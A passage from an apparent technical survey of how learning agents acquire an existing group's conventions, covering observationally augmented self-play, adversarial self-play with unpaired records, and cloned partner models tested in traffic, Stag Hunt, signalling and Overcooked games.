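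The comparison does not rank every pair of policies. If one policy agrees with A only at a junction and another agrees with A only on a bridge, neither is closer to A. But replacing some of a policy's actions with recorded actions from A always leaves it at least as close to A as it was before, and the data change a policy only in this way.

Let Π̄ᴬ(D) be the basin of A when the starting policy has been corrected with the dataset D. Theorem 1 applies to games with Markov strategic complements in which best-response dynamics always converge. It has two parts:

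- For any dataset D drawn from A, Πᴬ ⊆ Π̄ᴬ(D), so no starting policy that led to A before stops doing so.
- There is at least one state s whose recorded action Aᵢ(s) makes the basin strictly larger, so that Πᴬ ⊂ Π̄ᴬ(D) whenever D contains that record.

The proof of the first part compares two runs of the process. The first begins at a policy π in the basin of A and reaches A after k rounds. The second begins at the corrected policy π̄, which is at least as close to A as π. Because the game has strategic complements, the best response to π̄ is at least as close to A as the best response to π, and the same holds for the responses in every later round. The uncorrected run is at A after k rounds, so the corrected run must be at A too.

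For the second part, we start with a policy outside the basin of A and change its actions to those of A one state at a time. The policy ends up as A, which is inside its own basin, so the change at some state s must have moved it from outside the basin to inside. A dataset that contains the record for s will bring the policy from just before that change into the basin, and any further records from A can only move it closer to A.

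The proofs rely on keeping policies in order of closeness, a common approach to games with strategic complements. Supermodular games are a well-known class of these games in economics. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) shows that processes that let players change their actions in only one direction can identify the most extreme outcomes of unrestricted best-response dynamics.

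The theorem does not give the size of the enlarged basin or guarantee that every record will enlarge it. It also does not cover games without strategic complements. Tucker and colleagues make a broader claim, that starting from a model trained on such data can only improve the chance of learning the desired policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove this only under the theorem's conditions.

### An example with five road segments

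An invented example shows how quickly the basin can grow. Two drivers share a road with five segments, and a policy assigns a side to each segment. A driver loses one point on every segment where the two policies use different sides, and more than two points for each change of side along the way.

A driver facing a partner who uses the left on three segments and the right on two should stay on the left throughout. The driver loses two points this way, which is less than the penalty for changing sides once. In general, the best response is to drive every segment on the side the partner uses most often. The only equilibria are therefore "left everywhere" and "right everywhere". The game also has strategic complements, because the driver never has a reason to switch from left to right when the partner moves more segments to the left.

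Suppose the real group drives on the left. The simulation starts with one driver whose side on each of five segments is set by a fair coin toss, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely starting policies. The other driver responds by taking the majority side on every segment, the first driver responds to that, and both have reached an equilibrium. They therefore end up on the left exactly when the first driver started on the left on at least three of the five segments.

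| Segments observed | Left needed among the others | Starting policies that lead to the left | Probability of the true convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 16 of 32 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 22 of 32 | 11/16 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 28 of 32 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 0 of 2 | 32 of 32 | 1 |

With one segment observed, for example, the other four have 16 equally likely patterns, and 11 of these contain at least two lefts.

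The ideal, exhaustive search over equilibria would need only one observation, because a single car on the left rules out "right everywhere" and leaves one candidate. Best-response dynamics need three observations to guarantee the same answer, because the players respond to the whole starting policy, including the sides set by coin flip. Unlike the exhaustive search, however, this learning process works in larger games.

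### The training objective

The procedure above stores a policy as a table with a separate entry for each state, so it can change one entry without affecting the rest. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, and training it to give the right action in a few recorded states will carry over to similar situations only if it already represents the regularities of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that it cannot do this until it has had some experience of playing. They therefore keep training the network on the recorded data during self-play and gradually reduce the data's influence.

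Each simulated agent i adjusts its policy to

minimise L_PG(πᵢ | π₋ᵢ) − λ Σ log πᵢ(s, a),

where the sum runs over the records (s, a) of that agent's actions. L_PG is the negative of the policy-gradient estimate of the agent's reward, so minimising it raises the reward. Policy-gradient methods do this by making an action more likely when it leads to better results than expected. The other term is the behavioural-cloning objective, which makes the recorded actions more likely, and λ sets how much it counts.

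Lerer and Peysakhovich print a plus sign before λ, but they describe L_PG as something to minimise. As printed, the formula would train the agents to avoid the recorded actions. They say they want an equilibrium that fits the data, which means maximising the likelihood, so the sign must be a minus.

The logarithm makes the correction strongest where the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. When λ is 1, a record adds about 0.1 to the loss if the agent gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The supervised term counts every record however often the agent visits its state in the simulation, so the agent cannot avoid this penalty by staying away from that state. A penalty in the game's rewards would apply only when the agent reached that state.

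All the simulated agents learn at once, so one agent's data can also affect the others. If the records make one simulated driver more likely to keep left, the drivers it meets can get a higher reward by keeping left too. Their behaviour then gives the first driver a reason to keep left in places the data do not cover.

### Why the weight on the data should fade

A constant λ can bring back the problem of artificial equilibria in a milder form. Take the five-agent game again, with a record of one agent choosing A while the other four simulated agents choose B. If the agent with the record chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is 4(1 − p), because it earns 4 for joining the others and nothing for A. Adding the supervised term gives

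4(1 − p) + λ log p,

which is highest at p = λ/4 as long as λ is no more than 4. With λ = 1, the agent chooses A a quarter of the time, and the other four still do best by choosing B. Training can settle there even though it is not an equilibrium of the real game.

As λ falls towards zero, so does p, and the simulation moves to "all B". Reducing the weight removes the artificial equilibrium but leaves the agents with the wrong convention. The record has to influence the agents early in training, before the others settle on a convention.

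Lerer and Peysakhovich recommend letting λ approach zero for this reason, although they kept it fixed at 1 in their main experiments. In the 2018 version, they report that fixed and fading weights gave similar results. They suggest that any artificial equilibria had small basins of attraction in the games they tested. Some later methods keep a penalty for deviating from human data until the end of training.

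Experiments on language learning give a reason not to remove the data too soon. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, trained speakers and listeners both on records of a target language and by self-play, and varied the order. In one game, the listener reconstructed an object with six properties from the speaker's description. In another, it picked which of ten images matched an English caption.

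Agents did better when they learned from the records before self-play rather than after it. In a simple version of the object game with ten words, agents that learned from the records first were then able to use self-play to assign sensible meanings to the words missing from the records. Agents that first invented their own language did badly when they later learned from the records. Training on the records corrected the words they contained but left the others unchanged, so different words ended up with the same meaning.

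In the image game, agents that learned from the captions once and then switched entirely to self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. The alternating agents' performance on the target language usually fell during each period of self-play, then recovered during the next period of supervised learning and improved overall. Lowe and colleagues conclude that self-play can undo some of what an agent has learned from data. Their games have only one step, so the result may not carry over to driving or hunting, but it supports keeping the supervised term during much of training.

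### Traffic

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested OSP in three games with the same basic procedure. They first trained a group of agents by self-play as test partners. They then recorded states from the group's play at regular intervals, along with every agent's actions, and used these records to train a newcomer. They compared the newcomer with agents trained by cloning alone or by self-play without data. The benchmark for good coordination was how well agents played with their own training partners.

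In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich identified the left-hand and right-hand groups from their 20 training runs by averaging agents' actions at each location on the grid. They placed a newcomer trained with OSP among nine agents from an existing group. Two observations for each of the ten agents, or 20 in total, were enough for it to learn a compatible convention, and it earned nearly as much reward as agents earned with their original training partners.

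Lerer and Peysakhovich's charts cover up to 128 observations per agent. The scale for OSP runs from −10 to 5, while the scale for cloning, which failed with the same 20 observations, goes down to −200.

In the driving simulator, agents that faced the full collision penalty from the start of training could get stuck in a policy of never moving. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore increased the penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of the 800,000 training episodes.

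The traffic game is an easy test of choosing a convention, because self-play without data already finds the correct side in a fair number of runs. The communication game is a much harder test.

### Speaker and listener

In the communication game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to direct a listener to one of three landmarks, so at least 6,840 languages are possible. Both agents receive more reward the closer the listener is to the goal.

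Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 135 pairs and tested the effect of data on speakers and listeners separately. Cloning was enough for the speaker, whose policy is a table with one symbol for each of the three landmarks. The speaker can learn the whole table once the records cover all three landmarks. If each record shows a randomly chosen goal, the chance of covering all three, calculated from the rules of the game, is 88% with eight records and above 99% with 16.

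Cloning failed for the listener, which has to steer towards the landmark over many steps. The correct movement depends on the listener's position as well as the symbol, so a few recorded movements cover only a small part of what the listener has to learn.

OSP produced good listeners from a relatively small number of observations, probably because it needs them only for learning the speaker's symbols. The records include the speaker's actions, so the simulated speaker can learn the real symbols from them, much as a cloned speaker does. The simulated listener then practises with this speaker as often as it needs to and learns from the rewards how to reach each landmark.

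### A convention that self-play does not find

In the traffic and communication games, the alternatives are equally good, so self-play is not strongly biased towards any of them. In the Stag Hunt, self-play tends to end with both agents foraging, although hunting together gives a higher reward.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain this with a simple learning rule. Each agent has a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. It raises p when the partner hunts and lowers p when the partner forages. Let h be the payoff from hunting together and g the payoff from hunting alone. Let c be the payoff from foraging while the partner hunts, and m the payoff when both forage. An agent hunts if

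ph + (1 − p)g ≥ pc + (1 − p)m,

which means that p must be at least

p* = (m − g) / [(h − c) + (m − g)].

If both agents start above p*, they hunt, see each other hunt, and become more confident. If both start below it, they forage and become less confident. When they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on how fast each one learns.

With the payoffs used earlier, where h = 2, g = 0 and foraging always pays 1, p* is 1/2. If a lone hunter is injured and loses 2 points instead, p* rises to 3/4. If the two initial beliefs are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, both are above this threshold in only 1/16 of cases, and both are below it in 9/16. The basin of joint hunting has shrunk, although the reward for hunting together is the same.

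In a grid game, agents also have to discover how to hunt. Agents that move at random seldom reach the stag at the same time, so they get little evidence that hunting is worthwhile. In one version, Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away from the agents, and the agents never learned to hunt together, even when the penalty for hunting alone was moderate.

For the OSP experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich used an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. An agent earned 1 point for stepping on a plant. If both agents stepped on the stag at the same time, each earned 5 points, but an agent that stepped on it alone earned nothing. The plant or stag then reappeared elsewhere, and the game continued for 100 rounds. In every run, two agents trained together by ordinary self-play failed to find the hunting equilibrium.

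This left no hunters to serve as test partners, so Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some in a modified game where plants were worth nothing and an agent got 0.1 points for reaching the stag alone. These changes led agents to hunt together. Lerer and Peysakhovich recorded their behaviour and gave the data to a newcomer training under the original payoffs.

With a moderate amount of data, OSP often reached the hunting equilibrium. When it did, the newcomer earned almost as much with its hunting partner as two hunters that had trained together. It also earned more than agents trained by ordinary self-play earned with their own training partners, because those agents only foraged. Cloning alone was again not enough. The tests used up to 2,048 observations per agent, and OSP did not succeed in every run.

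Here the data led the simulated agents to a convention that self-play would otherwise have missed, rather than only breaking a tie between conventions. A simulated partner that has learned from the records to approach the stag makes hunting rewarding for the newcomer much earlier in training, so both have an incentive to improve at it.

The hunters' training also mildly tests the assumption that partners play an equilibrium. Plants were worth nothing in that training, so the hunters had no reason to pick up a plant that was on their way. In the original game, a best response would pick it up if doing so took no extra time. The hunters may therefore not have been playing an exact equilibrium of the game in which the newcomer met them, yet OSP still learned to work with them.

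Peysakhovich and Lerer had earlier tried to solve the Stag Hunt by making agents value their partner's reward as well as their own. Agents then learn to hunt together from a wider range of starting points, and in the simplest two-player game it can help even if only one agent values its partner's reward. This method pushes agents towards the better equilibrium whether or not an existing group plays it. OSP instead follows the observed actions, so records from a group of foragers should lead it to forage.

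### Limits of the method and its tests

All the partners in these experiments were software agents that had finished training. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave open whether OSP can produce agents that work with people in more complex environments. In a human group, some members may follow a convention more consistently than others.

Theorem 1 concerns two players who make exact best responses, while the experiments used neural networks that improve in small steps, in one case with ten agents. The theorem therefore explains why observations can help but does not guarantee success in any of the three games. Lerer and Peysakhovich stress that the result depends on the game and the training objective, and do not claim that OSP is the best way to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They suggest borrowing techniques from research on learning from expert demonstrations, where the data help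 a single agent find a good policy faster.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also limit policies to those that choose an action from the current observation alone. This excludes conventions such as "take turns going first", which require an agent to remember who went first last time. They expect that the same approach could work with records of whole sequences of play, but did not test this.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the agent stops learning when it joins the group. If training has led it to the wrong convention, it cannot correct the mistake by watching its new partners. They propose extending the method so that the agent continues training after it joins. Another open problem is how agents can settle on a convention when their interests partly conflict. In the three games they studied, no agent could gain by refusing to cooperate.

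Some conventions may also be hard to detect from actions in individual states. Two groups might act alike in any given state but usually reach different states. The supervised term compares actions state by state, so it would miss much of this difference. For games with such conventions, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest in the 2018 version combining OSP with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

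Finally, OSP needs each recorded action to be paired with an observation, because its supervised term connects the two. Tucker and colleagues developed adversarial self-play to use recorded actions when the observations behind them are missing.

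## Learning from actions recorded without their circumstances

Adversarial self-play (ASP), the method of Tucker and colleagues, is designed to use actions recorded without the observations that led to them. For example, a camera beside an English road can film thousands of cars in a day, but it can't record what each driver saw before turning the wheel. ASP keeps the self-play and the paired records of observationally augmented self-play (OSP) and adds a large set of unpaired records, which show which actions the group takes and how often, but not in which situations.

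To collect paired data, the designer needs access to the partner's inputs. With people, that can mean asking what they would do in many specific situations, whereas unpaired data only require watching them. *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives language as an example. It is easy to collect a large number of English sentences, but harder to collect ideas paired with the sentences that express them.

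### The mixed-team reward

Tucker and colleagues score a newcomer by its average reward across mixed teams of size N. If R(i, N − i) is the expected total reward of a team with i copies of the newcomer and N − i copies of the base agent, which already follows the convention, the mixed-team reward is

R̄ = [R(1, N − 1) + R(2, N − 2) + … + R(N − 1, 1)] / (N − 1).

In a team of three, this is the average over teams of one newcomer with two base agents and teams of two newcomers with one base agent. The newcomer therefore has to coordinate with copies of itself as well as with the base agents. A team of two has only one possible mixture, but its members may have different roles, so Tucker and colleagues test the newcomer in each.

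Because training alongside the base agents is impractical, ASP uses R̄ only as the final test and trains the newcomer on a substitute objective.

### What the discriminator does

A discriminator is a neural network that estimates the probability that an output, such as an action or a message, came from the group rather than from the agent in training. The discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart while the agent learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as the group's. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks, which use it to produce realistic images.

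Suppose the group chooses "left" 90% of the time and the agent chooses it 50% of the time. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of outputs from each, its best estimate of the probability that a "left" came from the group is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. For a "right", it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. The agent can lower its loss by choosing "left" more often. Once it also chooses "left" 90% of the time, the best estimate is 50% for either action, so the discriminator gives the agent no further training signal.

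ASP adds this pressure to the two terms that it takes from OSP. With P for the paired records, U for the unpaired records and θ for the agent's parameters, the agent minimises

L(θ) = L_self-play(θ) + λ₀ L_paired(θ, P) + λ₁ L_adversarial(θ, U).

The self-play term falls as the simulated team earns more reward. The paired term is the mean squared difference between the agent's outputs and the recorded ones. The adversarial term falls as the discriminator makes more mistakes. Setting λ₁ to zero gives OSP, and removing the self-play term as well leaves behavioural cloning.

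The discriminator receives outputs without their inputs, so it cannot distinguish two policies that produce the same outputs equally often in different situations. Tucker and colleagues illustrate this with CycleGAN, a program that turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without matched examples. If half the animals in each collection face left, the program could turn every left-facing horse into a right-facing zebra, and vice versa, without making its outputs easier for the discriminator to detect. They note that such reversals seem rare with images. The risk is greater with conventions, because swapping the meanings of two signals can produce a convention that works equally well but isn't the one the other agents use.

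The same limit affects driving, depending on what counts as an action. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, an action is a move in one of four directions or a pause. A group that keeps left and a mirror-image group that keeps right would make each move with about the same frequency, so a list of moves would reveal little about which side a group uses. The roadside camera does show this, because it records where the cars are on the road.

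### Counting the policies that remain

Tucker and colleagues estimate the value of unpaired data by counting. They consider a task with one step, S equally likely states and A possible actions, in which the group always takes the same action in the same state. With no data, any of Aˢ policies could be the group's, where the exponent is the number of states S. If U gives the exact frequency of each action, the designer knows that the group takes action 1 in n₁ of the states, action 2 in n₂ of them, and so on. The number of policies that fit is

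S! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × n_A!).

The following figures for ten states are calculated from this formula and do not come from the paper. With two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If the group takes each action in half of the states, 252 policies remain, one for each way of choosing five states out of ten. If it takes one of the actions in only one state, ten remain.

How much a paired record helps depends on how evenly the actions are split. When one action is rare, a record of it identifies the only state where it occurs, so only one policy remains possible. When the split is even, one record gives the action in one state, but 126 policies remain possible for the other nine. The unpaired data rule out some policies, and the paired records identify which of the remaining ones the group follows.

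The table extends the count to more actions. Its last column gives the average number of paired records needed to narrow the possible policies to one, if each record shows a new state chosen at random. Without unpaired data or self-play, the designer would need all ten.

| Actions and their use across ten states | All policies | Policies left by unpaired data | Share left | Pairs then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
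| 2 actions, used once and nine times | 1,024 | 10 | 0.98% | 5.4 |
| 2 actions, five times each | 1,024 | 252 | 24.6% | 8.3 |
| 5 actions, twice each | 9,765,625 | 113,400 | 1.16% | 8.9 |
| 10 actions, once each | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.036% | 9.0 |

Tucker and colleagues correctly conclude that unpaired data exclude the fewest policies when all actions are equally common. They also claim that the data exclude a smaller share of policies as the number of actions approaches the number of states, and the 2022 article repeats this claim. The exact count contradicts it, since the share of policies left falls from 24.6% to 0.036% as the number of actions rises from two to ten.

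The error comes from Stirling's approximation, which replaces ln n! with n ln n − n plus a small correction that includes a constant of about 0.92. The calculation has one such constant for every action, and the paper's notation drops them all. Dropping them is harmless if the number of actions stays fixed while the number of states grows, but the constants add up when the number of actions grows too. With ten actions and ten states, the paper's final expression reduces to ln 10. If this were read as an estimate, it would mean that the unpaired data had increased the number of possible policies.

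The claim is still partly true, because a designer wants to end up with one policy. The number of policies left rises from 252 to 3,628,800, while the number of pairs needed rises slightly. Unpaired data can therefore exclude nearly every policy yet remove the need for only one paired record out of ten.

By this count, the saving is close to half only when the group's actions are very uneven. But the count assumes that states are unrelated and leaves out the rewards. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, so one pair can determine the action in many states, and self-play removes policies that do badly at the task. Tucker and colleagues expect ASP to help most when the group's behaviour is clustered or has similar structure.

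### Three experiments

Tucker and colleagues compared ASP with OSP and behavioural cloning in three tasks. Some base agents make better partners than others, so they trained a new base agent in every trial and then used each method to train newcomers in that agent's convention. They report medians and quartiles because complex interactions within the teams can make performance vary widely.

The particle world has a speaker and an actor. The speaker sees the actor's position and sends the actor a message of 128 numbers at each of 40 steps. The actor sees only the message and moves one unit in any of four directions or stays still. They share a reward that rises as the actor approaches a target, and they get 10 points for each step the actor is within 1.4 units of it. Neither agent observes the target, which stays in one place throughout a trial, so they must discover its location from the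 rewards. Base pairs regularly scored about 350, which means the actor spent about 35 of the 40 steps near the target. Tucker and colleagues discarded any base pair that scored 300 or less.

Each new speaker and actor trained with up to six paired records, each containing a position and the message it prompted. ASP also had 4,096 of the base speaker's messages without their positions. The new speaker was then tested with the base actor, and the new actor with the base speaker, for 1,000 episodes each. Over 30 trials, ASP did significantly better than OSP and cloning with two, three and four paired records. With none or only one, the discriminator could not determine which position should produce which message.

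The target's location probably helped. If the target is near the bottom of the world, the speaker seldom needs to send the actor upwards, so the messages are unevenly distributed. By the counting argument, this is when unpaired data is most useful.

The next experiment used variational autoencoders. These networks have an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from those numbers. Two separately trained autoencoders use different codes, so one network's decoder cannot rebuild images from the other's encodings. Tucker and colleagues treated the code as the convention. They trained ten base autoencoders on pictures of handwritten digits, then tested each new encoder with the base decoder and each new decoder with the base encoder. The unpaired data were 2,048 encodings without their images.

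With encodings of 32 numbers, ASP produced better reconstructions than OSP for intermediate amounts of paired data. With 16 pairs, ASP's mixed networks began to capture more than the correct digit. With 32 pairs, their reconstructions were nearly as good as those of an autoencoder using its own decoder. The two methods performed similarly when there were too few pairs to identify the code, or so many that the discriminator helped little.

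Tucker and colleagues then kept 32 pairs and varied the length of the encoding. OSP and cloning tended to get worse as the encoding got longer. ASP improved between 8 and 32 numbers, because the longer encoding could carry more detail about each image, then got worse. The gap between ASP and OSP indicates that the discriminator added something, even though ordinary training already pushes an autoencoder's encodings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution.

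The last task is a lever game for three agents, with different rules from the game with unequal payoffs. Each agent receives a different number from 0 to 9, exchanges messages with the others and pulls one of three levers. The agent with the lowest number should pull the first lever, the middle agent the second and the highest the third. The team's score is the fraction of agents that pull the correct lever. For example, if the agent with 8 pulls the first lever and the agents with 3 and 5 both pull the second, only the agent with 5 is correct, so the score is 1/3.

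The rules specify the correct levers, so the conventions concern how agents tell each other their numbers. Messages pass through two layers of the network, and ASP worked better with a separate discriminator for each layer. Base teams pulled the correct levers more than 95% of the time. Over 20 trials with one or two newcomers per team, ASP and OSP both did far better than cloning. ASP also did significantly better than OSP in a test on the results for four, six and eight pairs.

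Tucker and colleagues report that, in each of the three tasks, there was some number of pairs with which ASP matched the other methods given twice as many. This describes the most favourable points on the curves, and ASP may not halve the number of pairs needed elsewhere. ASP also needed thousands of unpaired records to save a few pairs, which is worthwhile only where unpaired records are easy to collect.

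In all three experiments, the unpaired records were messages or encodings, each a list of numbers. A collection of such lists can reveal clusters, gaps and an overall shape that the newcomer can copy. If each record is instead one of five possible moves, even a large collection gives only five frequencies. The experiments are therefore better evidence for learning a language from its messages than for learning to drive from a list of steering movements.

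### People as partners

The 2022 article also tested ASP with people. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, either chose an encoding for the machine to read or interpreted one the machine had produced. In one task, the code placed images of digits on a flat surface in the pattern of a telephone keypad. When workers chose from five encodings, machines trained with ASP identified the correct digit 68% of the time, compared with 26% for OSP. When workers interpreted the machines' encodings, they were right 52% of the time with ASP and 33% with OSP.

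ASP did not help in every case. When workers chose encodings to show whether a digit was odd or even, ASP scored 61% and OSP scored 62%. An autoencoder trained with no partner data scored 69%.

The researchers designed the codes themselves, and the workers read an explanation with examples before they began. These results show that people can use a code a machine has learned with ASP, but the researchers did not test whether ASP can learn an existing human convention from records of people's behaviour.

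### When unpaired records mislead

Without paired data, ASP can learn the pattern of a convention but get its meaning wrong. In an autoencoder with two-number encodings, the new network reproduced the base network's clusters but assigned them to the wrong digits until it had eight pairs. In the lever task, the messages formed the correct clusters, but the newcomer could not match them to the agents' numbers without pairs.

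More paired records should not reduce expected performance, according to Tucker and colleagues, but unpaired records can reduce it if there are too few of them. If U contains only one action, for example, the discriminator pushes the agent to take that action in every state. Suppose the group takes an important action in only one state out of ten. The probability that ten unpaired records drawn at random don't include that action is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The designer would need 44 records to bring this probability below 1%.

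Tucker and colleagues saw this kind of failure early in their work. They note that it is easy to detect, because the agent's self-play reward falls while the discriminator can no longer tell the agent's outputs from the group's. They solved the problem by collecting more unpaired data and giving the adversarial term less weight.

A large dataset can also mislead if it comes from unusual circumstances. Suppose a designer films drivers at rush hour, when they brake often because the road is crowded, and then trains the newcomer in a simulator with light traffic. The discriminator has no information about the traffic, so it would push the newcomer to brake just as often as the filmed drivers. A paired record would avoid this mistake because it would include the car in front.

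Tucker and colleagues also question whether a newcomer should always conform. A team whose members have different strengths may do better than one whose members all behave alike, and a team that adopts one strategy early may never find a better one. Their more serious concern is that the discriminator can still detect unusual behaviour after training. It might help find fraud, but someone could also use it to target or punish people who do not behave like the majority.

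### Later work with incomplete records

Few researchers appear to have tried since then to learn an existing group's convention from actions alone. The 2022 article by the same team is the closest successor. Other researchers have worked with different kinds of incomplete records, usually for a different purpose.

*DM²* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) used the opposite kind of record, which shows the situations that agents reached but not what they did. It trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, using 1,000 recordings of other teams. Each agent had its own discriminator, which compared the situations it reached with those its counterpart reached in the recordings. Each agent also received the task reward. The teams learned faster than agents that trained independently on the task reward alone. The recorded agents had to have trained together, but it made little difference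 whether their recordings came from the same battles. This kind of record could show which side of the road a group uses, but *DM²* trained whole new teams and did not test an agent that joins an existing one.

The value of such records depends on whether different actions lead to visibly different results. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) studies agents that learn a convention while playing together and see only the outcomes of each other's actions. Because the agents know the rules, they can work out how likely each action was to produce the outcome. But if every failure to coordinate leads to the same bad outcome, an agent learns very little about what its partner did.

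An agent can also recognise a familiar team without ever seeing its teammates' actions or the full state of the world. In *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), an agent first trains with several teams and learns a good response to each. It records its own observations and actions, and uses them to train a network that estimates which team it is with. When it later joins one of the teams, it weights its responses by these estimates. The agent must have played with each team before, so it does not learn from records alone.

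Research on language models has removed the need for pairs in some translation problems. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text, into another's without any matched examples. The method uses adversarial training and requires that translating there and back recover the original. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the adversarial training, which it describes as computationally intensive, with a simpler linear translation. Such methods rely on the two sets of embeddings having a similar geometry. If a group could exchange two of its signals without changing anything else, a newcomer could not tell from the geometry which is which and would still need a pair.

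Research on learning a group's language has continued to use records that pair messages with what the agents observed. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) gave a newcomer records of what the speaker and listener observed, the message and the listener's action. Their method first uses self-play to train a separate community, which develops its own language. For each record, the method finds the message that this community's speaker would have sent after the same observation, and the newcomer learns to translate between the two languages. The method could not match the messages without the speaker's observation.

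In a driving game where each agent knew only its partner's destination, the translating newcomer did well with very little data, and clearly better than a newcomer trained by imitation. The imitator overtook it as the dataset grew. But when the map included a heavily penalised central area that the recorded drivers mostly avoided, the imitator's performance dropped sharply even with 1,000 recorded episodes, while the translator's changed little.

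## Building a model of the partner and training against it

A designer with paired data can also train a newcomer in two separate steps. The first step uses behavioural cloning to build a partner model ĝ, a policy that stands in for the future partner. The second step freezes ĝ, places it in the simulator and uses reinforcement learning to

maximise J(π₁, ĝ) over π₁.

A frozen partner acts like part of the environment, so the newcomer faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

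In observationally augmented self-play (OSP), the simulated partners keep learning from the game's rewards, which pushes them towards an equilibrium. A clone doesn't change after it is trained on the data, which is an advantage when the real partners don't play an equilibrium. For example, if the cooks in a kitchen usually take the long way to the stove, OSP's reward term pushes the simulated cooks towards the short way. A clone keeps taking the long way, and the newcomer learns to plan for that.

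The clone is less useful in situations that the records don't cover. OSP's simulated partners have at least learned to do something sensible there, whereas the clone's behaviour is the neural network's guess. How much this matters depends on where the newcomer goes. Let π̂ be the best response to the model and π* the best response to the real partner g, and suppose the model is never wrong by more than δ about the return of any policy. Then:

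- J(π̂, g) ≥ J(π̂, ĝ) − δ, because the model overrates π̂ by at most δ.
- J(π̂, ĝ) ≥ J(π*, ĝ), because π̂ is the best policy against the model.
- J(π*, ĝ) ≥ J(π*, g) − δ, because the model underrates π* by at most δ.

The newcomer therefore loses at most 2δ by training against the model. But with a small dataset, the error is low only for policies that lead to situations like the recorded ones, and one badly overrated policy is enough to make training select the wrong one. Suppose plan A earns 10 points with both the model and the real partner. Plan B earns 2 with the real partner but 12 with the model, because the model passes every dish across a counter that no recorded cook used. Reinforcement learning will find and select plan B, which researchers call exploiting the model's errors.

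### Cooking with a cloned partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tried this approach with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them.

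The experiment used five kitchens:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the work.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a loop and collide if they choose opposite directions.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

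Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They removed games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split these games into two groups, using one to train the clone that the newcomer would practise with and the other to train a human proxy for testing.

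To help them generalise from so few games, the clones received 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full layout. They also sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the program made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

Carroll and colleagues compared the best response to the clone with agents trained by self-play and by population-based training, which trains several agents together and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. They also tested the clone itself as a newcomer. As a benchmark, they trained one more agent directly against the human proxy, to see how well an agent could do with a perfect model of its partner.

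In four of the kitchens, the best-response agent started training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Agents that started with a competent clone often never learned to cook, because the clone earned the reward for them. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses the same gradual switch and extends it to teams of three, where one or both of the newcomer's teammates can be clones.

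Agents trained by self-play or in a population performed very well with partners like themselves, but with the human proxy they had difficulty doing even as well as the clone. The best response to the clone did better than these agents and came closer to the benchmark.

An experiment with planning, which was practical in only two kitchens, showed how much the score can depend on the partner model. The planner did well when it planned around the exact proxy it would play with. When it planned around the clone and then played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both models came from people playing the same game, but they differed enough to ruin the plan. The planner and its partner also acted without any randomness, so nothing broke the loop.

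Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents, and each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response to the clone outscored the other two types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, a person and this agent together scored more than two people did.

Overall, its advantage over self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. This analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person was not trying to cooperate. Some participants, for example, spent the game getting in the agent's way, perhaps to see how it would react. When Carroll and colleagues analysed all the data, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

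In the Coordination Ring layout, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained against the clone tended to follow the person's direction when it was carrying onions, but took the shorter path regardless when it was fetching soup.

The agent trained with the clone did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the reinforcement learning itself went badly, and the agent left its partner to do most of the work. People also learned during a game how to keep out of an agent's way, but the clone never learned during a game, so an agent trained with it could not learn to make use of a partner who adapts.

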